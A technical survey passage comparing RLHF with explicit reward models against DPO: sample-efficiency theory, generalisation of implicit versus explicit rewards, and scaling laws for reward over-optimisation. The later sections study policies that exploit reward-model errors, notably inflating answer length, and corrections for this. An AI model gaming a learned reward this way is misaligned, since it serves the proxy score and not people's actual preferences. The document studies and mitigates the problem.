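Suppose a response has two tokens, and its reward is 2 if the second token is "good" and 0 if it is "bad". A reward model can compute this reward from the second token alone. Suppose also that the reference policy follows a first token of "X" with "good" 10% of the time, and "Y" with "good" 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the value of "X" is $\log(0.1e^2 + 0.9) = 0.49$ and the value of "Y" is $\log(0.9e^2 + 0.1) = 1.91$. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds of "Y" against "X" by about 4.1, although the first token has no effect on the reward.

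A policy trained by RLHF must learn the same probabilities. In the second stage, it can generate as many responses as the developer's compute allows and learn from their scores which beginnings tend to lead to good responses. In ordinary DPO, the labelled pairs are the only evidence about both the reward and the value function.

### How many comparisons each method needs

To turn this into a statistical result, Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the policy writes two tokens. Each token has $d$ features, but only $k$ features of the first token affect its part of the reward directly. They measure the average squared error of the estimated reward margins after $n$ comparisons. For the explicit reward model, this error is at most of order

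$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}$$

apart from a factor that depends on the confidence level, while for DPO it is at least of order $d/n$ in the worst case. DPO's problem is the value function. The reward for the first token depends on $k$ features, but its value also includes an average over the second token, which can involve all $d$. The policy therefore loses the simplicity that the reward model can exploit.

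With $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 10$ and 100,000 comparisons, and ignoring constant factors, the expression is 0.03 for the reward model and 0.10 for DPO. With 10 million comparisons, the values are 0.003 and 0.001. The result favours the reward model only while $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$, or 1.1 million comparisons in this example. Beyond that point, DPO is not necessarily more accurate, because the reward model could instead use the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which also has an error of order $d/n$.

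RLHF's advantage holds over a smaller range of dataset sizes when the policies themselves are compared. The bound on how far the RLHF policy falls short of the optimum is of order $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$, while the DPO bound remains of order $d/n$. Each is multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. If those factors are equal, the RLHF bound is smaller only up to about 48,000 comparisons in the same example.

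The reward model's small error also depends on a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients towards zero. Reward models are usually trained without this penalty, and in that case the theorem does not show that they have an advantage over DPO on this task.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier analysis that does not require sparse rewards. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and that the policy's log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. The table shows how far each method falls short of the best possible expected reward, leaving out constants, logarithms and a term from the KL penalty.

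| | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $d_P/(\beta n)$ |
| Reward model is off by up to $\epsilon$ | $\sqrt{d_R/n} + 2\epsilon$ | $d_P/(\beta n)$ plus the smaller of $2\epsilon$ and a term proportional to $\beta$ |

If the two dimensions are equal, the DPO bound is smaller once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$. With 1,000 features and 10,000 comparisons, the RLHF bound is 0.32, while the DPO bound is 0.1 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.0 at $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ also slows DPO's training in this analysis, because the number of gradient steps needed is proportional to $1/\beta$. But a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference. Nika and colleagues find the best compromise at a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives DPO an error of the same order. The comparison then depends only on whether the reward or the policy has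 more dimensions.

They argue that RLHF should do better with language models because there are usually fewer comparisons than dimensions. However, their DPO bound holds only when $n$ is large enough, so this argument partly goes beyond what they prove. They also expect policies to need more dimensions than rewards in tasks with several steps, which agrees with the token-level argument.

The second row favours DPO. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward, more data will not remove the $2\epsilon$ from the RLHF bound, whereas DPO's extra term can shrink if the developer lowers $\beta$ as the data grow. This requires the KL divergence between the best policy in the class and the optimal policy to stay bounded, which is a strong condition. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy almost never produces inferior responses, so the divergence grows without limit unless the policy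 class can also avoid them.

The two analyses also measure success differently. Nika and colleagues measure expected reward alone, so staying close to the reference policy lowers a method's score. Shi and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward because both methods were designed to optimise that difference. They find a gap between the methods even when the reward and the policy have the same number of dimensions.

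### Experiments with GPT-2 and the limits of the theory

Shi and colleagues tested their four cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with prompts from a safety dataset. They used an existing harmlessness scorer of the same size as the "true" reward, so they could control how good each model was. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. They then compared online DPO with RLHF, which used a regression loss instead of PPO for stability.

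RLHF did better when only the policy was weak. DPO did better when only the reward model was weak, and also when both were weak, which the team attributes to the reward model being the weaker of the two. When neither was weak, multiplying the rewards by a larger factor gave RLHF a clear advantage. The theory predicts this, because online DPO approximates the RLHF objective less accurately as the rewards get larger.

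They also trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, labelled for either overall quality or safety. With less data, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. These reward models had no sparsity penalty, so the theorem does not directly explain their advantage, though the token-level argument might.

The experiments are small. Each setting had three random seeds, the online runs took two to three hours on four GPUs, and the team did little tuning. A program supplied the reward, so the experiments also leave out the difficulties of human labels. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the small scale and point to larger published comparisons that fit their predictions, but those studies were not designed to separate the four cases.

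A more basic objection is that the proofs rely on artificial model classes. In *DDO-RM*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use the theory to motivate their own method for training on a learned reward, but they call the theory's strongest separations "stylized constructions" that depend on assumptions about the reward and policy classes. They rely only on the weaker conclusion that a reward can sometimes be easier to learn than a policy. Gopalan and colleagues criticise the example in which DPO never leaves the reference policy, because the example needs two responses with exactly equal rewards. Their own example avoids the tie but still has only three responses and one parameter.

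It is also hard to tell how misspecified a large language model is. With one label per pair, a model with billions of parameters may fit nearly every training comparison, so a good fit does not show whether it could represent the optimal policy for all prompts. The projection result applies to unlimited data, where the model cannot fit each pair separately. With a finite dataset, a poor DPO policy could result from overfitting, likelihood displacement or too few comparisons rather than misspecification.

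RLHF's advantage over DPO depends on a good reward model. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model explains why DPO beat PPO in one of the original DPO experiments, where the reward model was fine-tuned from GPT-2 Large for only three epochs. A developer who sees RLHF lose to DPO could test this explanation by training a stronger reward model and rerunning RLHF with the same policy.

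## How well explicit and implicit rewards judge unseen responses

Developers can also use a DPO policy as a judge by ranking responses by their implicit rewards, and can compare it directly with an explicit reward model trained from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. Rafailov and colleagues left open how the two would compare out of distribution, on data unlike the training data. They called for a fuller study, though their early results suggested that DPO policies generalise about as well as PPO policies.

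### The first accuracy measurements

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models with two to seven billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one preference dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The table shows the accuracies averaged over the three language models.

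| Training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

On data similar to their training data, explicit and implicit rewards are about equally accurate. On the other datasets, the explicit reward model had higher average accuracy in all nine combinations of model and training data, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Across all their out-of-distribution settings, Lin and colleagues report a mean gap of 3 points and a maximum of 7. The gap also appeared when they changed only the prompts (from Reddit posts to news articles) or only the model that wrote the responses.

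However, when the smallest model learned from Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots, its implicit reward was about a point better than the explicit reward model on two of the other five datasets. The implicit reward also scored 60.1% on RewardBench, compared with 56.3% for the explicit reward model.

### Benchmarks that favour one or the other

Public benchmarks have not settled whether explicit or implicit rewards judge unseen responses better. In *RewardBench* (2024), recent DPO models scored well except on older preference test sets, and they scored clearly worse without their reference policy.

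*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared existing 13-billion-parameter models that had learned from the same preferences, and found that implicit rewards still did better than explicit ones. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each test pair, and one contains a subtle error. Each response comes in a short version, a long version and a long version with formatting, so the wrong answer often looks more impressive.

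| Preference data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, reference policy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so none of these is a good judge, but the implicit reward scores higher in all four comparisons. Mathematics and code make up half of the benchmark's domains, and later experiments found that implicit rewards trained on chat can judge those subjects well.

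Newer benchmarks provide less evidence on this comparison. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for explicit reward models and for language models prompted to act as judges, but none for implicit rewards. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models across diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO picks the better of two responses 55.4% of the time, against 70.0% for the best 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The gap is large, but the two models come from different developers and differ in their training data as well as in how they compute the reward.

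### A puzzle in learning to summarise

Swamy and colleagues set out conditions under which training an explicit reward model first cannot produce a better policy than training directly on the preferences. Their experiments came close to meeting those conditions, but using a reward model still produced a better policy.

They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They then trained a DPO policy and an explicit reward model from the same checkpoint, using the same human comparisons. To optimise against the reward model, they used DPO again instead of PPO. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new preference pair. This is a form of online DPO, although the policy generated all its summaries in one batch before the training round. Both procedures therefore used the same optimiser,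 settings and number of gradient steps, and differed only in their preference pairs.

With GPT-4o as judge on 600 posts, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used fewer human comparisons. Without new human labels, a round of online training also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO.

This is odd because the reward model learned about people's preferences only from the same comparisons. By the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. Summaries sampled from the policy contain no new human judgements either.

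### The rival explanations

One popular explanation is that feedback on the policy's own output is more useful than feedback on other text. Swamy and colleagues object that the feedback here comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, and that in principle one could compute the optimal policy from that reward model without sampling. This is a good argument that the samples add no new information, but they could still help a training run of ordinary length.

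Another possible explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference outside the training comparisons. The team accepts that this contributes, but both of their procedures used the same regularisation, and they cite earlier work in which adding a KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.

The new pairs might also make the optimisation easier, even if the original pairs already determine the solution. If so, adding more pairs should help more. But when the researchers added prompts from the supervised data, which nearly tripled the training set, the win rate barely changed.

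Online training improved the DPO policy even with a narrow dataset, which had summaries only from the supervised model and winners picked by GPT-4o. The team built this dataset to test whether reward models make better use of varied data, since the OpenAI comparisons include summaries from many sources.

The remaining possibility is that explicit reward models judge unfamiliar responses better, as Lin and colleagues found. Swamy and colleagues' measurements support this. They compared an explicit reward model, a reward computed from the policy's log-probabilities without a reference policy, and DPO's implicit reward. The explicit model did best on held-out human comparisons and DPO's reward did worst. The order was the same when the rewards were used for best-of-N sampling with increasing N.

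(The poor result for DPO's reward seems to contradict RM-Bench, where removing the reference policy made judges worse. The difference is in the training. Liu and colleagues removed the reference from models that had been trained with one, whereas Swamy and colleagues trained without it from the start.)

Better judgement of unfamiliar responses still needs an explanation of its own, because the explicit model was already ahead on familiar ones.

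### How a simple judge could narrow the search

Swamy and colleagues propose that summarisation has a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write. In their maze example, a reward model can learn from comparisons to prefer routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every cell.

On this account, reward-model training finds a simple reward that explains the choices, and the second stage then looks for the policy that is optimal for it. Two-stage RLHF therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches the whole policy class. With limited data, the smaller set contains fewer wrong policies that fit the comparisons.

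They prove that if the second stage loses nothing, and the resulting policy's implicit reward is itself in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$, two-stage RLHF returns the policy in $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. DPO would return the same policy if its search were restricted to $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$, but they see no obvious way to impose that restriction without first training a reward model. The argument also assumes that large networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones. There is plenty of evidence for this in deep learning, but no proof for reward models. The idea is close to the sample-efficiency theory of Shi and colleagues, in which a policy must learn a value function as well as a reward.

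In best-of-N selection, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This fits the view that judging summaries is fairly simple.

If the hypothesis is right, online training should also stop helping when generating is no harder than judging. The team first tested this with two-word summaries, which need very little planning. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. Next they replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears, in order, in the generated one. Computing this score requires the human summary, and a policy that knew that summary could copy it. Online training did not help here, but a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

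These predictions could have failed, but other explanations can account for both results. A reward model can hardly predict the wording of an unseen human summary, and a bad reward model would not help the policy regardless of how hard generation was. With two-word summaries, the recorded pairs probably include a much larger share of what the policy might write, so DPO has fewer unseen responses to score wrongly.

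The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will vanish with enough human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this up to the full dataset, and conclude that a policy would need far more data than they had to close the gap.

### Judging without generating

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the hypothesis does not imply that implicit rewards are inaccurate because the same network has to generate good answers as well as recognise them.

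Suppose each prompt $x$ has a set $C(x)$ of correct responses. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if

$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x)\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

Multiplying the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, gives such a policy. The rescaling shifts every implicit reward for the prompt by the same amount, so the correct responses have implicit rewards exactly $\delta$ higher than the incorrect ones.

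If the reference policy answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, then with $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the new policy answers correctly about once in 45 million. It is useless for generating answers, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but finding one can be very hard. They trained explicit and implicit rewards from Pythia 1B on pairs in which the chosen response was a valid cycle and the rejected one was an invalid ordering of the same points. On new networks, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit one 0.980. The DPO-trained model produced no correct cycles when asked to generate them, even for networks from its training data.

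### Tokens and hidden representations

Razin and colleagues trace the accuracy gap instead to how a training step on one pair changes the scores of other responses. They simplify by freezing the network's hidden representations, so that training changes only the last layer. For an explicit reward model, a step on the pair $(y_w, y_l)$ then changes the reward of another response $\bar y$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\; \bar h\cdot(h_w - h_l)$$

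where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ the margin, and the three vectors $h$ represent the prompt together with each response. The individual tokens matter only through these vectors, and such vectors tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

For example, a prompt might ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with "Yes" as the chosen response and "No" as the rejected one. Suppose the representations are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No", (0.8, 0.6) for "Sure" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "Never". The difference $h_w - h_l$ is then (2, 0). The step teaches the reward model to prefer "Sure" to "Never", though it has seen neither, by raising the reward of "Sure" in proportion to 1.6 and lowering that of "Never" by the same amount.

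For an implicit reward, the last layer holds one vector per token, and the same training step moves only the vectors for "Yes" and "No". The scores of "Sure" and "Never" don't change. Their probabilities do, because all the probabilities must add up to 1, but both change by the same factor, so the margin between them stays at zero throughout training. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds for all one-token responses absent from the training data, and that an explicit reward model can rank such responses correctly if the representations are well arranged.

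Longer responses can make things worse. Every token $a$ in the other response then interacts with every token $b$ in the chosen one, with the coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p_b(a) - p_a(b) + \sum_v p_a(v)\,p_b(v)$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the places where $a$ and $b$ occur, and the indicator is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The coefficient multiplies the similarity of the hidden states at those two places. Suppose that at both places the model gives "Yes" and "Sure" 40% each, and spreads the rest over many other tokens. If the chosen response has "Yes" and the other response also has "Yes", $\rho$ is about 0.52, and training raises the other response's reward. If the other response has "Sure" instead, $\rho$ is about −0.48, so this part of the update lowers the reward of a response with the same meaning. Words that can replace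 each other compete for the same probability.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In a controlled test of this account, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that express agreement with a statement and four that express disagreement, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were only about 2% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit rewards were ranking nearly all the paraphrases in the wrong order. The team trained the whole network, so the effect does not depend on frozen representations.

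They also trained six models with one to eight billion parameters on two ordinary datasets, UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for mathematics. For the chat models, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
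| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the fifth row, the subject is still mathematics and only the form of the responses has changed, yet the implicit reward's accuracy falls from nearly perfect to chance. When the subject changes, implicit rewards do at least as well as explicit ones. After training on mathematics, both are close to guessing about chat and code, so the tie there means little. After training on chat, the implicit reward is ten points better than the explicit one on mathematics and code, and even does better there than on held-out chat pairs. Razin and colleagues do not explain this, and leave open whether implicit rewards are consistently better in some cases.

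They also tested two simpler explanations for the gap. An implicit reward uses the hidden state at every token, whereas an explicit one normally uses only the last, so they trained explicit reward models on the hidden states at every token. They also trained implicit rewards without a reference policy. Neither difference explained the gap.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Razin and colleagues found implicit rewards about ten points less accurate than explicit ones on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, while Lin and colleagues had found a difference of less than two points. The two studies used different models and training settings, and Lin and colleagues chose their settings by searching for the best accuracy on UltraFeedback.

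### What the two papers disagree about

Swamy and colleagues mainly try to explain why the final policy is better after two-stage training. Razin and colleagues measure how accurately the reward model judges responses. They do not dispute Swamy and colleagues' explanation, and say that generation-verification gaps may well cause differences between trained policies.

The papers disagree about why implicit rewards are less accurate than explicit reward models on held-out comparisons. Swamy and colleagues also explain this with the generation-verification gap, arguing that an implicit reward needs more data because it has to represent something more complicated. Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the implicit reward's reliance on specific tokens, and suggest that this may be another reason DPO policies fall behind.

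The Hamiltonian experiment refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can judge. It is weaker evidence against the claim about data, because the theorem shows that a policy can judge responses perfectly but generate them very badly, not how many comparisons it takes to find such a policy, and the experiment covers a single artificial task. The paraphrase results are more direct evidence for the token account, but the two-word summaries are harder for that account to explain. If dependence on tokens caused most of the difference between the policies, it would probably hurt short responses too, unless nearly all the likely words had already appeared in training.

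It is also uncertain how much a judge's accuracy affects the policy. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of online DPO on Gemma 2B, using either an explicit or an implicit reward to choose the best and worst of eight responses. Ordinary DPO had given the model a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. The implicit judge raised this to 11.1%, and the explicit judge, which was more accurate, raised it to 13.9%.

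Malik and colleagues found a much weaker connection between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it with PPO. Nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores between about 50% and 69% produced policies of nearly equal quality, with average benchmark scores between 59.5 and 60.7. Three others, which the team built from a different version of Llama than the policy, scored 69% to 73% on RewardBench 2 but raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to between 54.5 and 56.4. With best-of-N sampling, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87 across 113 reward models. An explanation of why implicit rewards misjudge paraphrases therefore applies directly to best-of-N, but could leave most of the difference between DPO and PPO policies unexplained.

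## Responses outside the training comparisons

A reward model's average accuracy on unfamiliar responses understates the risk of training against it. Best-of-N and PPO search for responses with high scores, and some of those scores are high only because the reward model is wrong. The harder they search, the more of these responses they find, until the outputs get worse by the preferences the reward model was trained to predict. This decline is called *over-optimisation*. DPO trains on recorded pairs without querying a reward model, but its policies also drift towards responses that nobody compared, and their quality declines in much the same way.

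### Summaries that got worse as the reward rose

Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to measure over-optimisation. They trained a series of PPO policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on about three quarters as many comparisons as the final one. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

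The experiment went well beyond normal use. The paper shows samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250, whereas the final policies had divergences of 18 and 14. But the divergence grows quickly as the penalty weakens. With this reward model, it was 3.8 at $\beta = 0.10$, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05.

Even when the policy trained against it stayed at an ordinary distance from the supervised model, the final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on only 62.3% of pairs of the policy's summaries, compared with 69.7% of pairs from the supervised model. Some of this drop may be because the policy's summaries were harder to choose between. Labelers also agreed with one another less often on them (about 60% of the time, compared with 71%).

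### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Mapping the whole curve for many reward models would cost too much with human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

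With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward over the initial policy followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. The paper writes them as α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, $a$ is how much the policy gains per unit of distance, and $b$ is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

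Best-of-N's gain over the initial policy peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, best-of-N's gain reaches its maximum of 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25 ($d = 2.5$), or about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, the KL divergence is 10 and the gain falls to 1.16.

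Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and they say it probably fails near the starting point.

Larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was about the same for every proxy and $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, although the team found no clean formula for the effect. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

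More surprisingly, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy reward at a given divergence but not its gold reward. The penalty made training settle closer to the reference policy, much as stopping early would. This finding may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits how much damage a bad reward can do but doesn't steer the policy away from the reward's mistakes.

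KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimisers. For best-of-N it grows with the logarithm of N, and for PPO without a penalty it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. PPO therefore needs a larger divergence both to improve and to over-optimise. At equal proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak in gold reward.

Random error in the reward model explains only part of the pattern. Suppose that the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in proxy score is then noise, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed requires another cause, such as errors that grow as responses become less like the training data.

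### How much optimisation the data can support

The square root of the KL divergence arises in best-of-N sampling because the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Best-of-N has a divergence of about $\log N - 1$, so even a perfect reward model gives a gain of only about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ for a divergence of $K$.

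Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of comparisons, $M$. In their model every response has an independent, normally distributed reward, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. Whatever the training method, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second term can be understood by counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and nothing is known about the rest. The best any policy can do is pick the winner among those $2pM$. A developer should therefore let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies an increase of about 0.7 nats.

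To test the dependence on $M$, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain over all values of N followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy, the $R^2$ was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for $M$. $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The data clearly support strongly diminishing returns from more comparisons, but the exact formula is less certain.

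The theory also leaves out a reward model's ability to generalize from the responses it was trained on to similar ones, which is what makes it useful. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, with no policy training and no human labels.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same curve in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO sets a finite target for the margin. SLiC's loss is $\max(0, 1 - m)$ for a margin $m$, so a pair stops affecting training once its margin reaches 1. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons, using seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

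For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy and got worse almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. Runs with a weak KL constraint were often at their best after a quarter of the first epoch, before the policy had seen most of the pairs, so memorising repeated examples can't explain why they then got worse.

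Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues, with win rates in place of gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is essentially the best-of-N formula, did about as well. The fits therefore show that the curves have the same general shape, but they are not evidence of a common cause.

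Developers also get little warning from the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a discernible relationship with the win rate.

DPO goes wrong because its loss does not determine the probability of a response that nobody compared, such as C in the earlier three-response example. This cause differs somewhat from that in two-stage RLHF, where optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates. To see where the probability goes during DPO training, the team trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference pair. With each of the three losses, substantial probability moved to paths that were not in the data.

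An explicit reward model's loss doesn't determine C's score either. But the model's score for C is fixed before the policy starts training, and that training balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. DPO has no such intermediate step, so the gap in the data affects the policy directly.

### Length as a shared failure

Errors involving length are the easiest to trace through both methods, because length can be measured by counting tokens. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model from 2020 preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. An appendix gives these figures as 66.0% and 76.2%. When labelers improved a summary by making it longer, the model (89.2%) and other people (88.6%) preferred the edited version about equally often.

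Labelers mildly preferred longer summaries, and the reward model amplified this preference. Given two summaries from the supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model, labelers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 60.3% of the time. Some preference for length is reasonable, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. PPO training then made the policies' summaries longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect of length with a logistic regression that predicted people's choices from the two models' identities and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's advantage over the supervised model.

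DPO can amplify a small difference even more. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen responses were on average 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and 8% longer in the Reddit data. After DPO training, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

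To find out why, Park and colleagues measured how well length predicted the implicit reward. Length had little or no relationship to the reward on the recorded responses, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variance on the policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO exploits errors on unfamiliar text, as reinforcement learning does.

Part of that correlation arises because longer answers have more tokens to sum over. The implicit reward adds up $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tokens, and this quantity is positive on average in text that the policy generates. If it averages 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer totals 10 and a 200-token answer totals 20, whether or not the policy has learned to favour length. The doubled answers are therefore better evidence of a length problem than the correlation is.

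### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues correct DPO by subtracting a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the original objective. The derivation then runs as before, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\,|y_w| - \alpha\,|y_l|\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that 73.1% of people prefer a 40-token summary to a 30-token one, so the log-odds are 1. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the difference in length accounts for 0.5 and the policy needs to learn a margin of only 0.5. If the 30-token summary were the preferred one, the policy would have to learn a margin of 1.5. Training therefore pays less attention to pairs in which the longer response won.

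With this term, answers stayed much closer to the supervised model's length, and GPT-4's overall preferences changed little, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The benefit is clearer when answers of equal length are compared. Ordinary DPO can also produce short answers if $\beta$ is large, but the corrected policies beat those by close to 20 percentage points on HH-RLHF and 15 on the Reddit posts.

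On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of an epoch and reached its best win rate there. The corrected run improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

Another correction, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood so that length has less effect. It shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

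For explicit reward models, Park and colleagues cite methods that separate length from quality while fitting the reward. A developer can also subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the score before reinforcement learning. At the exact optimum, this gives the same policy as the corrected DPO loss, and the developer can try another value of $\alpha$ without training a new reward model.

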